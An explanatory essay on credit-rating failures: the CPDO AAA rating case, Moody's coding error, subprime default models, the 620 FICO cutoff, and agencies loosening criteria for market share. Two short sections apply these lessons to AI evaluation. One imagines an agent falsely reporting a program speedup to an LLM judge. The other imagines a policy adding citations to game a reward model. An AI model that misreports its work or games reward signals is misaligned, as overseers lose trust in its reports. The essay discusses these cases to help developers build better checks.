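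### One year passed and two years failed

The committee still had to decide how long the low spreads would last. The notes earned AAA if it assumed a long-run level of 40 basis points for one year and 80 for the next nine, but not if it assumed the level would stay at 40 for two years. Jagot found no reason for choosing one year except that it produced the AAA rating, and called the distinction "arbitrary, irrational and unreasonable".

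In a rough calculation with the formula above, ignoring random shocks, the extra year makes a difference of about 10 basis points after two years. A spread that starts at 36 basis points reaches about 48 in the version that passed and about 38 in the one that failed. At full leverage, that difference is worth 1.5 percent of the principal a year, and the notes have only ten years to make up their shortfall.

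Standard and Poor's was cautious in one assumption. The companies in the index changed every six months, but the agency allowed for defaults as if each group stayed in place for 18 months, which Jagot accepted as a reasonable stress. However, the agency left out the cost of downgrades. When a company loses its investment-grade rating, it drops out of the index, and the manager must buy back the insurance on it at a higher price. Several potential investors asked ABN Amro whether the rating took this into account. The bank decided not to ask Standard and Poor's because it feared opening "a can of worms" and delaying its sales.

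With so little margin, the agency needed to rerun the simulation for every new issue. It did not do this for the first of the Rembrandt notes, two later versions for Australian investors. On September 5, 2006, it rated that issue AAA using month-old results that assumed a starting spread of 36 basis points. Spreads had since fallen to 31.85 basis points, and at that level the notes would have failed the simulation.

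On October 31 the agency gave the second version, which the councils bought, a AAA rating without running any simulation, because it treated that version as a copy of the first. By then the agency's staff had realized that the volatility should be 25 percent and that lower starting spreads worsened the result. According to Jagot, the notes would not have received a AAA if the agency had corrected even one of these two inputs.

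### A better score in a riskier market

In the simulation, the CPDO failed less often when the assumed long-run spread was higher. This was odd because spreads rise when investors see more risk of default, so a higher long-run spread should mean a riskier market. At 15 times leverage, insurance sold at 100 basis points brings in 15 percent of the principal a year, compared with 6 percent at 40 basis points. The simulation set the number of defaults separately, so the extra income came with no extra defaults. Jagot thought this might explain the result, but she could not tell whether the model was at fault or the trading strategy really worked that way.

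Because of the anomaly, a higher long-run spread made the test easier for the CPDO, though it had made the test harder for ABN Amro's earlier product. An analyst used to the earlier product might have mistaken 100 basis points for a severe assumption when it was a generous one. At least one person at Standard and Poor's thought that ABN Amro had effectively "gamed" the model, intentionally or not.

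Other employees blamed pressure from the bank more than the model. One of the agency's directors wrote in an email that Drexler "simply bulldozed it through", according to the trial's opening submissions, quoted by Michael West Media. A senior analyst who had worked on the rating said that such ratings "had nothing to do with the model". Both accounts partly fit the evidence. The bank had searched for inputs that passed, but it also had to persuade people to use them, and those people eventually chose a different combination that also passed.

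Later arrangers may have found it easier to get the rating they wanted. *Further Amended Statement of Claim* (Banton, 2023), filed for another group of Australian investors, alleges that Standard and Poor's released its CPDO model in March 2007 and that arrangers used it to find the highest interest payments that would still allow their target rating. If so, they could repeatedly adjust a deal and test it against the model, as CDO arrangers had done for years.

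### Spreads that the models almost ruled out

Even with the volatility corrected to 25 percent, the agency's model understated how far spreads could rise. Gordy and Willemann tested the corrected version starting from March 20, 2007, when the spread on the combined index was 31.6 basis points. In the model, the spread had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 70 basis points within six months, but it reached 73.2 on July 30. In 10 million simulated paths covering a full year, the spread never rose above 102, but by February 20, 2008 the actual spread was 144.5.

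The model also underestimated extreme movements before the crisis. Gordy and Willemann converted each day's change in the spread into a shock that would follow a bell curve if the model were right. They measured the kurtosis of these shocks, which is higher when extreme values are more common and equals 3 for a bell curve. For the three years before June 2007, it was 14.4. Raising the volatility to 35 percent, the agency's original figure, would have matched the overall size of the shocks in those years, but the model would still have made extreme shocks far too rare.

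The indices were too new to have been through a recession. Trading in the American one began in October 2003 and in the European one in June 2004, so even the correct figure of 28 percent described only a fairly calm period. Data on individual companies went back further and showed that the market conditions of late 2007 were not unprecedented. The average spread on A-rated companies was 99 basis points in October 2002, compared with 54 in November 2007, when the first CPDO defaulted.

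Gordy and Willemann wrote with hindsight and say they do not mean to criticize the original rating opinions. They acknowledge that late 2008 might seem an unfair test for any model, but point out that an AAA rating is supposed to cover extreme situations. Other agencies had objected before the crisis. They report that Fitch concluded in April 2007 that the first CPDOs did not deserve even AA, and that the Canadian agency DBRS thought reasonable models could justify either AAA or BBB.

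Standard and Poor's kept the first CPDO at AAA until February 20, 2008, when it cut the rating to BBB+. On March 10 it cut the rating again, to BBB-, which is still investment grade. Gordy and Willemann estimate that a nearly identical CPDO had by then fallen to 14.3 percent of its face value, close to the 10 percent at which investors would be cashed out. It recovered to 83 percent by early May but collapsed in November. The councils' notes had already cashed out in October.

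Perhaps such notes should not have been rated at all, as Varma argues in *On rating Rembrandts*. An AAA company usually declines for years before it defaults, while a CPDO is riskiest early on, when its leverage is highest. A failed CPDO also costs investors 90 percent of their money, far more than they would typically lose when an AAA corporate bond defaults. A pass mark based on the chance of default over ten years reflects neither difference.

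### An error in the Moody's model

Moody's also had to build a new model for CPDOs, and it gave the first one its top rating, Aaa, in September 2006. In January 2007 an American investment bank's own version of the model produced a different result from Moody's, and an analyst at the agency was asked to find out why. The analyst found a coding error, later investigated by the SEC (2010), that had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for the notes of 11 issuers, worth just under $1 billion.

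Moody's corrected the code in February, but in April a rating committee voted to leave the existing ratings unchanged. Its members worried about the agency's reputation, among other things, and thought they couldn't justify downgrades without admitting the error. Moody's began to downgrade the notes only in January 2008, citing market conditions. The *Financial Times* revealed the error that May, and Moody's later dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure it had jurisdiction over ratings decided in Europe.

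New CPDOs still earned Aaa after the correction. According to the *Financial Times* reports that Gordy and Willemann summarize, Moody's had made two other changes that offset the correction, including a cap on how volatile spreads could become. The agency reportedly dropped a third change because it "did not help the rating". Gordy and Willemann removed the cap and tried other plausible corrections, but in 20 million simulated paths, the spreads for companies rated Aa, A and Baa never all reached their November 2007 levels at the same time within eight months.

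The Moody's model assumed that a company's spread depended on its rating. In March 2007 the agency gave Aaa to a CPDO from the Swiss bank UBS that sold insurance only on financial companies. The CPDO defaulted eight months later, although the four companies that Gordy and Willemann could identify in its pool were still rated A or better. The market had lost confidence in those companies well before the agencies did, and a model that based spreads on ratings could not account for that.

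### The defences and the appeal

Standard and Poor's argued at the trial that the councils should have understood the notes before buying them. Jagot replied that this was like allowing only people who understand the principles of flight to travel by plane. The agency also objected that the court would be regulating its methods. She answered that the case was about whether any reasonable agency could have acted as this one did, not about which sound method to choose.

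ABN Amro argued that it had hired an independent agency to do the rating. CLMR's *Federal Court Ruling a Landmark Decision Against Credit Ratings Agency* explains that the judge rejected this defence because the bank knew the rating was misleading. She ordered the bank, the agency and Local Government Financial Services, which had sold the notes to the councils, to each pay a third of the councils' losses.

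After the ruling, Standard and Poor's said "we reject any suggestion our opinions were inappropriate" (IBTimes UK, *S&P Loses Landmark Case for 'Misleading' Investors with Faulty AAA Credit Rating*). *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke, 2014) reports that on appeal, however, it accepted that the rating was flawed. It argued instead that it owed no duty of care to investors whose names and number it did not know, and that such a duty would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees".

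Three appeal judges disagreed in June 2014. They found that the agency knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so it could have worked out that there would be at most 80 investors. Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* reports that they also found that none of the councils could have second-guessed the rating. The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* (2015) says the trial judgment is believed to be the first against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct. Clarke worries that the decision lets investors recover their losses without trying to assess the risk themselves.

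### A judge that takes the agent's word for it

An LLM judge can be in the same position as the rating committee. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to speed up a program, and the agent falsely reports that it has cut the running time from 28 seconds to 15. A judge that sees only the report may assess the rest of the work carefully and still give a high score for the speedup. Asking the judge to reason more carefully won't help much if it still relies on the false number. The developer has to time the program, or have software do it, and give the judge that result instead of the agent's.

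A judge's scores may also change meaning on unfamiliar work. Suppose a developer has checked a judge against experts on short factual answers and found that a score of 8 out of 10 nearly always meant a good answer. If the same judge then grades 50-page research reports, an 8 may mean something quite different, just as AAA did for a CPDO. The developer therefore needs to check the judge against experts again on a sample of the reports.

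The CPDO case also suggests two easy tests. A developer can change a doubtful assumption slightly and see whether the grade changes, as it did when the agency extended the assumed period of low spreads from one year to two. The developer can also make a piece of work worse on purpose, for example by removing the evidence for its main claim, and have the judge score it again. If the score goes up, the judge is faulty, even if nobody yet knows the correct score.

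## Mortgages made to fit a credit score

ABN Amro won its AAA rating with the help of a false number, but the models that agencies used for American subprime mortgages could fail even when every input was true. After lenders changed how they chose borrowers, the same model that had worked reasonably well on earlier loans predicted far too few defaults on later ones.

Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records, who pay higher interest and fees. Lenders sold most of them to banks that pooled the loans and issued bonds backed by the payments, a process called securitization. Many of these bonds ended up in CDOs. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) reports that subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005, and that the share of loans sold for securitization rose from under 30 percent in 1995 to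 over 80 percent in 2006.

### What the agencies measured

To rate a mortgage pool, as with a CDO, the agencies first estimated its losses. Standard and Poor's used a statistical model called LEVELS for this. The agencies worked from a standard list of facts about each loan, including its size, the type of interest rate, how much of the borrower's income and assets the lender had documented, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the house's value. The most important fact about the borrower was the FICO score.

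Software from the Fair Isaac Corporation calculates this score from a person's history of borrowing and repayment, ignoring income and assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. A higher score means a lower chance of trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Mortgages last much longer, and researchers at Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, found in 1993 that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter over three to five years.

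### Two pools with the same average

The simplest way to game credit scores would be to exploit the average score of a pool of loans. American Banker's *Moody's Tackles FICO Averages* reports that Henry Engelken, an analyst at Moody's, warned about this. He compared two pools of six loans, both with an average score of 700, and counted a loan as bad if it was at least 90 days overdue.

| Pool | Scores | Expected share of bad loans |
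|---|---|---|
| Uniform | six at 700 | 1.59% |
| Mixed | two at 600, two at 700, two at 800 | 3.14% |

Loans at 600 go bad 7.69 percent of the time, compared with 1.59 percent for loans at 700. Loans at 800 can't offset that 6.1-point increase, because they can be at most 1.59 points safer than loans at 700. Engelken calculated that the mixed pool was about as risky as an average score of 660 would suggest.

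Some evidence suggests that issuers built pools this way. In April 2006, Inside Mortgage Finance's *Emergence of ‘Barbell’ Credit Scores in More Subprime MBS* reported that subprime issuers were mixing a broader range of scores in a single deal and that investors had begun examining the loans more closely. Shortform's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* summarizes a stronger claim by the writer Michael Lewis, that the agencies gave AAA ratings to pools with an average score of 615 in which half the loans scored 550 and half 680.

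Even if they did, the gain from the trick would have been modest. Moody's figure for loans at 550 is 12.5 percent. If the odds of a bad loan fall by the same proportion with each point between 600 and 700, Lewis's pool would have about 7.3 percent bad loans, compared with 6.1 percent for a pool where every loan scored 615. The trick also fails if the rater estimates each loan's risk separately and adds up the results, instead of using the average score. Keys and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Fitch and Standard and Poor's used scores to set default probabilities for individual loans. The trade report therefore shows that mixed pools existed, but not that they fooled the agencies.

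### What buyers of loans did not pay for

Rating each loan separately does not help if the same credit score changes meaning. Economists call facts like the FICO score hard information, because a lender can write them down and a buyer can check them. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by interviewing an applicant or studying the file, for example, that the applicant may soon lose a job or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Someone buying thousands of loans can't verify these judgments, so they won't pay extra for them. Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008) identify seven informational frictions of this general kind in subprime securitization.

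Suppose 100 people with the same credit score apply for mortgages, and ten of them would default. An interview costs $200, a default costs $50,000, and interviewing everyone would identify six of the ten. A lender that keeps its loans will spend $20,000 on interviews to avoid $300,000 in losses. It rejects those six and makes 94 loans, of which four default, so an analyst who fits a model to its records will find that people with this score default 4.3 percent of the time.

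Now suppose the lender sells its loans at a price that depends only on the score. It has no reason to pay for interviews, and it would lose a sale by turning anyone away. It lends to all 100 of the same applicants, and ten default. Their scores haven't changed, so the model still predicts 4.3 percent.

### Defaults on either side of 620

Keys and colleagues looked for this effect at a score of 620. In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac and its sister company, Fannie Mae, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers below that score. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces the cutoff to the two companies' research, which linked about half of defaults to borrowers with scores below it. Keys and colleagues argue that investors in subprime loans used the same cutoff, which made a loan at 621 easier to sell than one at 619. The lender then had more reason to investigate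 the borrower at 619, since it might have to keep the loan.

They used records of more than a million securitized home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. The number of Americans with each score changes smoothly around 620, so without a cutoff the number of loans should too. They fitted one smooth curve to the scores below 620 and another to those above, and measured the gap where the curves met the line:

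Y = α + βT + θf(s) + δT f(s) + ε

Y is the number of loans at a given score, s is the distance of that score from 620, and T is 1 at or above 620 and 0 below it. The function f is a flexible polynomial that equals zero at a score of 620, so β is the size of the jump there. If Y is instead the default rate, β measures the jump in defaults.

The number of loans with little or no documentation of income jumped at a score of 620, by about 110 percent on average and by 73 to 193 percent in individual years. Defaults also rose at 620, although the higher scores should have made them very slightly less common. For loans made in 2005, the default rate 10 to 15 months later jumped by 2.3 percentage points at 620, compared with an average rate of 7.8 percent across all scores. For 2006 loans, it jumped by 4.4 points, compared with an average of 15.5 percent. In a separate comparison that allowed for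 differences in loan terms, borrowers scoring 615 to 619 were 10 to 25 percent less likely to default after a year than those scoring 620 to 624.

Interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and average incomes in the borrowers' neighborhoods were about the same on both sides of 620. Loans with full documentation had a similar jump in numbers at 600, but no significant jump in defaults. That fits the theory, because full paperwork leaves a loan officer less to discover.

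Georgia and New Jersey provided a further test when they passed strict laws against predatory lending in 2002. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools containing loans from Georgia in particular, and securitization fell sharply in both states. The jumps in loan numbers and in defaults shrank while the strict rules were in force, and returned soon after the states relaxed them. They returned so quickly that borrowers were probably not inflating their own scores to reach the cutoff, since doing that usually takes three to six months.

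### Whose cutoff was it?

Bubb and Kaufman accept that lenders changed how they screened borrowers at 620 but dispute the reason. In *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), first circulated in 2009, they argue that lenders adopted the cutoff as their own rule for when to look harder at an applicant. The main sample in the 2009 version consisted of loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards. In that sample, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not.

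The original data could not settle this because they contained only loans that had been sold. Lenders might have sold twice as many loans above the line because they sold a larger share of their loans there, or because they made more loans there. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly combined loans sold to private buyers with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with low documentation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig then added loans that banks had kept, and again found that securitization affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

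The dispute matters for policy because, if lenders would have used the cutoff anyway, making them keep some of their loans might not make them more careful. It matters less to someone reading the scores, since under either explanation a borrower at 621 had received less scrutiny than one at 619 and was a worse risk.

### Old model, new loans

The 620 studies compare loans made at the same time. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) tracks subprime lending over ten years. A lender that uses soft information charges different rates to borrowers who look identical on paper. In 1997 the FICO score and loan-to-value ratio explained only about 3 percent of the variation in subprime interest rates, but by 2006 they explained almost 50 percent. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also narrowed, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as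 for higher ones. The published version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

They then built a default model similar in approach to LEVELS:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = b₀ + b₁ × FICO score + b₂ × loan-to-value ratio + b₃ × interest rate + …

The remaining terms cover the type of loan and any penalty for early repayment. Loans with low documentation have their own weights. Rajan and colleagues estimated the weights from loans made in 1997–2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans. They then applied those weights to loans made in 2001–2006, when lenders sold about 70 percent.

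The model predicted too few defaults in each of those six years, and the error grew over time. It predicted that about 6.1 percent of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9 percent did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom a loan officer's judgment would have been most useful. Meanwhile, the average FICO score of subprime borrowers rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, so anyone who watched only the scores would have thought the loans were getting safer.

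As a check, Rajan and colleagues applied the same method to low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly low. They predicted defaults on these loans from slightly earlier ones, and the average error was not significantly different from zero.

### Falling house prices and fraud

The obvious rival explanation is the fall in house prices. A borrower in difficulty can usually repay the loan by selling the house if its price has risen, but not if it has fallen below the amount owed. Foote, Gerardi and Willen attribute the crisis largely to a house-price bubble and caution that economists understand bubbles poorly. Rajan and colleagues tested this explanation by giving their model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after a loan, which no forecaster could have known when the loan was made. The table shows how many percentage points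 the predicted default rate was below the actual rate.

| Version of the model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year on all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted each year, with later house prices included | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Falling house prices explain much of the error, especially for the 2006 loans, but not all of it. They can't easily explain the errors for loans made in 2004 or earlier, because the national price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones, even though both kinds were concentrated in largely the same zip codes. Rajan and colleagues acknowledge that falling prices and careless screening may have made each other worse, but they did not test this.

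Kiefer and Mayock (2020) pose a more serious challenge in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*. They tested default models on many kinds of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, and the models also did badly on loans made after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. They argue that loans with the same score and down payment can have different outcomes in different years because house prices and household finances change differently after the loan is made. A failed forecast is therefore not in itself evidence that lenders stopped screening. Better evidence is the narrowing of interest rates, the difference between low- and full-documentation loans, and the defaults around a credit score of 620.

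Fraud could produce similar errors, since a model will underestimate risk if someone falsifies its inputs. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin presented evidence in 2013 that issuers had misrepresented the quality of the loans behind their bonds. *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Real Estate Research, replied that any deception had little or no effect on what investors decided to buy. Fraud is also hard to separate from careless screening. Rajan and colleagues point out that a careful lender could have discovered an inflated house value, so some of the false data got through because nobody was checking.

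The agencies do not seem to have made up for these errors elsewhere. Among pools of loans from 2005 and 2006, those with the largest prediction errors had little or no extra subordination beneath their AAA tranches. Standard and Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60 percent, but only in November 2007.

### Features that stop signalling quality in AI answers

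A reward model depends on the same kind of inference from past examples. Suppose its training data contain 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. Of the correct answers, 40 cite a source, compared with 10 of the wrong ones, because people who looked up the facts tended to mention where they found them. An answer with a citation is therefore correct 80 percent of the time, and the reward model learns to score answers with citations higher.

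A policy trained on those scores will learn to add citations. Suppose it adds them to 48 of every 50 correct answers and 48 of every 50 wrong ones. An answer with a citation is then correct only half the time, but the reward model still gives it the extra points. Average scores rise although no answer has become more accurate. If the policy also stops doing work that earned no points, as the lenders stopped interviewing, accuracy will fall while scores rise, which researchers call over-optimization.

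Citations can stop predicting good answers faster than credit scores stopped predicting repayment, because a language model can add a citation to any answer, while lenders had to find more people who already had the right scores.

Developers can collect human judgments of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Refitting the mortgage model every year similarly cut the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 to 15.1 points, but the model was still fitted to loans made under earlier conditions. AI developers can at least get new judgments within days. They can also check the value of citations by having experts grade answers with and without them at several points during training. If the 80 percent figure is falling towards 50, the reward model should no longer give points for citations.

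Using a more powerful reward model may not help if its training data are just as old. Kiefer and Mayock found that machine-learning models also deteriorated quickly on loans from other periods. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made the simpler statistical model more stable but did little to stabilize their random forest, which combines many decision trees. Even a reward model that fits old answers well can't learn from them what a citation will indicate once a policy has learned to add one to every answer.

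## How the rating agencies loosened their own criteria

The mortgage models went out of date because lending changed. Agencies could also weaken a model themselves or hold back a better one, and documents that emerged after the crisis show that fear of losing business affected several of these decisions.

On August 10, 2004, Moody's introduced a new method of rating CDOs that dropped its diversity test. The Arizona Daily Star, drawing on company documents and interviews with more than 50 Wall Street professionals, reported that the change made it easier for arrangers to concentrate a pool in one area. In September 2005, Moody's staff compared the two methods and found that, for CDO bonds rated Aa or higher, the new method's estimate of the chance that defaults in the pool would affect the bonds could be 73 percent lower than the old method's.

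As a rough illustration, a tranche with an estimated 0.5 percent chance of default over ten years would miss AAA on the Fitch figures used earlier, where the limit is 0.19 percent. Cutting the estimate by 73 percent brings it to about 0.14 percent, so the tranche qualifies even though the pool is unchanged.

The new method's lower estimates of risk did not necessarily mean a looser standard, because the old binomial method was crude and a method that handles correlation directly could reasonably give a different answer. But the new method put pressure on competitors whether or not it was more accurate. A week after the announcement, an executive at Standard and Poor's urged colleagues to adjust the criteria for CDOs of commercial property because of the "threat of losing deals". Those CDOs were a separate line of business from subprime mortgages, so the timing does not prove that she was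 responding to Moody's.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Treble Damages, Civil Penalties and Permanent Injunction* (2013), filed against Standard and Poor's, quotes a May 2004 email about a large mortgage deal that the agency had just lost to Moody's. The writer explained that Standard and Poor's had required at least 10 percent more protection against losses, and thought the only way to compete was "a paradigm shift in thinking". The complaint also alleges that the agency lowered its criteria after losing two large Japanese deals the same way. It presents only one side's case, using evidence selected from millions of pages.

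Richard Gugliada, a former managing director at Standard and Poor's, told the newspaper that the period was a "market-share war where criteria were relaxed". He said he had known it was wrong, but that the alternative was to turn the business away.

### An update with market-share goals

The evidence about CDO Evaluator is firmer because Standard and Poor's itself acknowledged the facts. In 2015 it agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. The NZ Herald reported that the agency did not admit wrongdoing, although Attorney General Eric Holder said it had acknowledged improper conduct in an agreed account of events.

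The Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* describes how the agency worked to replace CDO Evaluator in 2004 and 2005. At the outset, the head of its global CDO group wanted the new version to have little effect on deals below investment grade, where a tougher model would cost the agency business. He wanted ratings on investment-grade deals to improve by two or three notches so that the agency could win more of that market. By his own account, he and another manager resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because they expected those changes to hurt the agency's market share.

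He had developed a default matrix himself, and in May 2004 he told staff to begin testing it with customers. He later said this was partly a business decision. The agency eventually dropped his matrix and kept working on the new version, E3.

The agency planned to release E3 some time after July 11, 2005. Before the release, it sent information about E3 to several investment banks, and one of them complained.

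| Type of pool | Original goal for the update | The bank's view of E3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated assets | Little change | The agency would give up its advantage over Moody's and Fitch |
| Higher-rated assets | Ratings two or three notches better | Moody's and Fitch could already do better than E3 |

On July 20, the manager who by then ran the CDO group reported that the agency had "toned down and slowed down" the release until it could deal with these results. In its complaint, California identifies the bank as Bear Stearns and alleges that the agency later used a diluted version called "E3 low".

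An agency can have good reasons to show a new model to the people who will use it, since they may find mistakes. But this bank objected that E3 would make the agency less competitive, which is not evidence that E3 was wrong. Under the agency's own code of practice, first published in September 2004, the fee an issuer pays was not allowed to be a factor in the analysis.

### The delayed mortgage model

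The same agency was slow to replace LEVELS, the model it used for pools of mortgages. Frank Raiter, who ran the agency's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 until he retired in 2005, described the delay to a Senate subcommittee (Raiter, 2010, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*).

According to Raiter, the 1996 version of LEVELS was based on about 250,000 loans, and a version introduced in late 2002 or early 2003 on about 650,000. His group then collected data on 2.8 million loans for the next version. By early 2004, its preliminary analysis suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans, the latter being a category between prime and subprime. The agency adjusted the old model in March 2005, but as far as Raiter knew, it never used a version based on the 2.8 million loans.

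He blamed a shortage of staff and computing support. Management had turned down requests to fund the new version in three successive budgets without giving reasons, while revenue from mortgage ratings had grown tenfold in a decade. His group already rated 92 to 96 percent of the market, so a better model could hardly have brought in more business and could have lost some.

California's complaint alleges that the agency delayed LEVELS 6.0, a new version of its model, to protect its market share. The mortgage group allegedly recommended releasing it by August 2004, after tests showed that it would lower the ratings of many types of mortgage bonds. In a March 2005 email quoted in the complaint, Frank Parisi, a director who worked on the model, wrote that the agency could have released it months earlier if it had not needed to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A figures to protect its market share.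 The agency allegedly used LEVELS 6.0 only for deals rated from May 2007 onward, and left out its new equation for the probability of default.

The two accounts differ on which data went into which version and on the reasons for the delay. Both reasons could be right, because managers who expect a better model to reduce revenue have little incentive to pay for one.

Raiter believes that a version of LEVELS based on the larger data set would have made the worst subprime deals unprofitable. That is an opinion about a model nobody used, but tests by Rajan, Seru and Vig suggest how much newer data could have helped. Refitting their own default model every year considerably reduced its errors, but they remained large. An up-to-date LEVELS might therefore have corrected a good part of the error and still predicted far too few defaults.

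### Old grades and new evidence

A better model can also cast doubt on ratings an agency has already given. If it rates last year's AAA bonds only A, the agency must either downgrade them or explain why it rates similar old and new bonds differently. Raiter says that the staff who monitored existing ratings did not use the new rating models, and that upper management opposed re-rating old bonds because it would make ratings more volatile and might reduce revenue.

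The agency faced this choice when subprime borrowers began to miss payments. In November 2006 the head of the group monitoring mortgage bonds circulated a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". In more than half of the subprime deals the agency had rated that year, loans in serious arrears equaled at least a quarter of the protection beneath the lowest rated tranche.

On February 7, 2007, her group recommended a public warning on tranches from about 30 deals and an internal watch on about 20 more. Five days later, a committee that included staff who rated new deals approved warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals. She wrote at the time that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues recalled her regularly complaining that executives would not let her downgrade subprime bonds as she wanted because they feared for the ratings business.

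By June the group had rerun all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996. On average, the loans in serious arrears exceeded all the protection beneath tranches rated BBB or lower. On July 10 the agency announced that it might downgrade 612 classes of subprime bonds. From February until then, it had kept rating CDOs built largely from such bonds without adjusting its CDO criteria for the downgrades its own analysts expected.

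### Twelve points more AAA than the model allowed

Emails show what some people intended, but not how much the ratings changed. Griffin and Tang measured the change by comparing the ratings an agency's model allowed with the ratings the agency gave. Their data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 came from one agency, which their later work identifies as Standard and Poor's.

The model calculated how much subordination a AAA tranche needed, and the rest of the deal could be rated AAA. One CDO held 210 assets from 91 borrowers, with an average rating of B+. In Griffin and Tang's own simulation of that pool, a AAA tranche needed 46.5 percent subordination, so at most 53.5 percent of the deal could be rated AAA.

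They define the "adjustment" as the actual AAA share minus the share the model allowed. In the 2009 version of their study, the adjustment averaged 12.1 percentage points, and 84 percent of adjustments were upward.

| Deals, grouped by the AAA share the model allowed | Allowed by the model | Added | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| All 916 | 63.4% | 12.1 points | 75.5% |
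| Highest fifth | 85.3% | about 0 | 85.3% |

A high rating can result from an arranger tuning a deal to the model or from the agency going beyond what the model allowed. The adjustment helps to tell these causes apart. Tuning raises the share of the deal that the model allows to be rated highly. The adjustment is added on top of that share, so it must come from something the agency did outside the model.

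The agency said that it also considered factors the model left out, such as the manager's experience, outside insurance and emergency credit lines. Griffin and Tang found that these three factors added less than 1 percentage point to the share of the variation in adjustments that they could explain. The best predictor was the model's own result, and the deals with the lowest model figures received the largest adjustments. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because any error that makes the model's figure too low also makes the adjustment larger. But errors in both directions would tend to cancel out, so they would not produce an average adjustment of 12 points. The average also grew every year after 2004, reaching 18.2 points in 2007.

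Deals with large adjustments did worse than the others, though they should have held up at least as well if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes. Among CDOs of the same type, an adjustment 10 points larger was associated with roughly 38 percent higher odds of a more severe downgrade by July 2009, or about 21 percent higher with the full set of controls.

Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007 the agency ran the model with a looser AAA standard than the one it had published, allowing a higher chance of default. In the 2012 published version of their study, they report that 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs from that period met only the agency's standard for AA. Around April 1, 2007, new deals began to meet the published standard, but the agency kept monitoring older deals under the looser one. Griffin and Tang searched extensively for an announcement of the change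 and found none.

The looser pass mark added about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share, less than the adjustments did. "Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?" concludes that, with both taken into account, the average AAA tranche had only as much protection as a BBB rating required. The paper's 2009 version put the resulting difference in value at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

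### Shopping or catering?

An issuer can get a rating that is too high without any agency lowering its standards. In rating shopping, the issuer asks several agencies and uses the most favorable rating, which may be the one with the largest honest error. In rating catering, an agency loosens its own standards to win or keep the business. Disclosure could largely fix shopping, because investors who knew which agencies an issuer had asked and not used could allow for it. The same disclosure would not let them correct for catering, because the agency would already have inflated the rating they see.

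Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested the two explanations against each other. Their first test used 2,790 CDOs. The odds of later default for a deal rated AAA by only one of Moody's and Standard and Poor's were about 0.28 times those for a deal rated AAA by both, or 0.37 times after allowing for the interest rate that investors had demanded at the start. If the agencies had stuck to their standards, the deals with two AAA ratings should have been safer, because they had passed two separate examinations.

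That result counts against pure shopping, but only 11 percent of the deals had a single rating, and those deals may have been unusual. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, by Benmelech and Dlugosz, had found the opposite, that tranches rated by one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Griffin and colleagues reply that many of the worst downgrades came after that date, and that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the bonds inside CDOs rather than the CDOs' own tranches.

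For the second test, Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions each agency had used for 716 CDOs that both had rated. The agencies' default probabilities differed by 30 percent on average and their default correlations by 57 percent. When run through the same model, the two sets of assumptions supported AAA shares that differed by an average of 6 percentage points. Yet in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96 percent by value received AAA from both.

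When one agency's model allowed a smaller AAA share than its competitor's, that agency tended to adjust its result upward. Suppose the Standard and Poor's model allows 70 percent of a deal to be AAA and the Moody's model allows 80 percent. If Standard and Poor's stuck to its own standards, it would have no reason to consider the Moody's figure, but Griffin and colleagues found that it typically added about 7 points to its own result in such a case. When the positions were reversed, Moody's added about 3.5 points.

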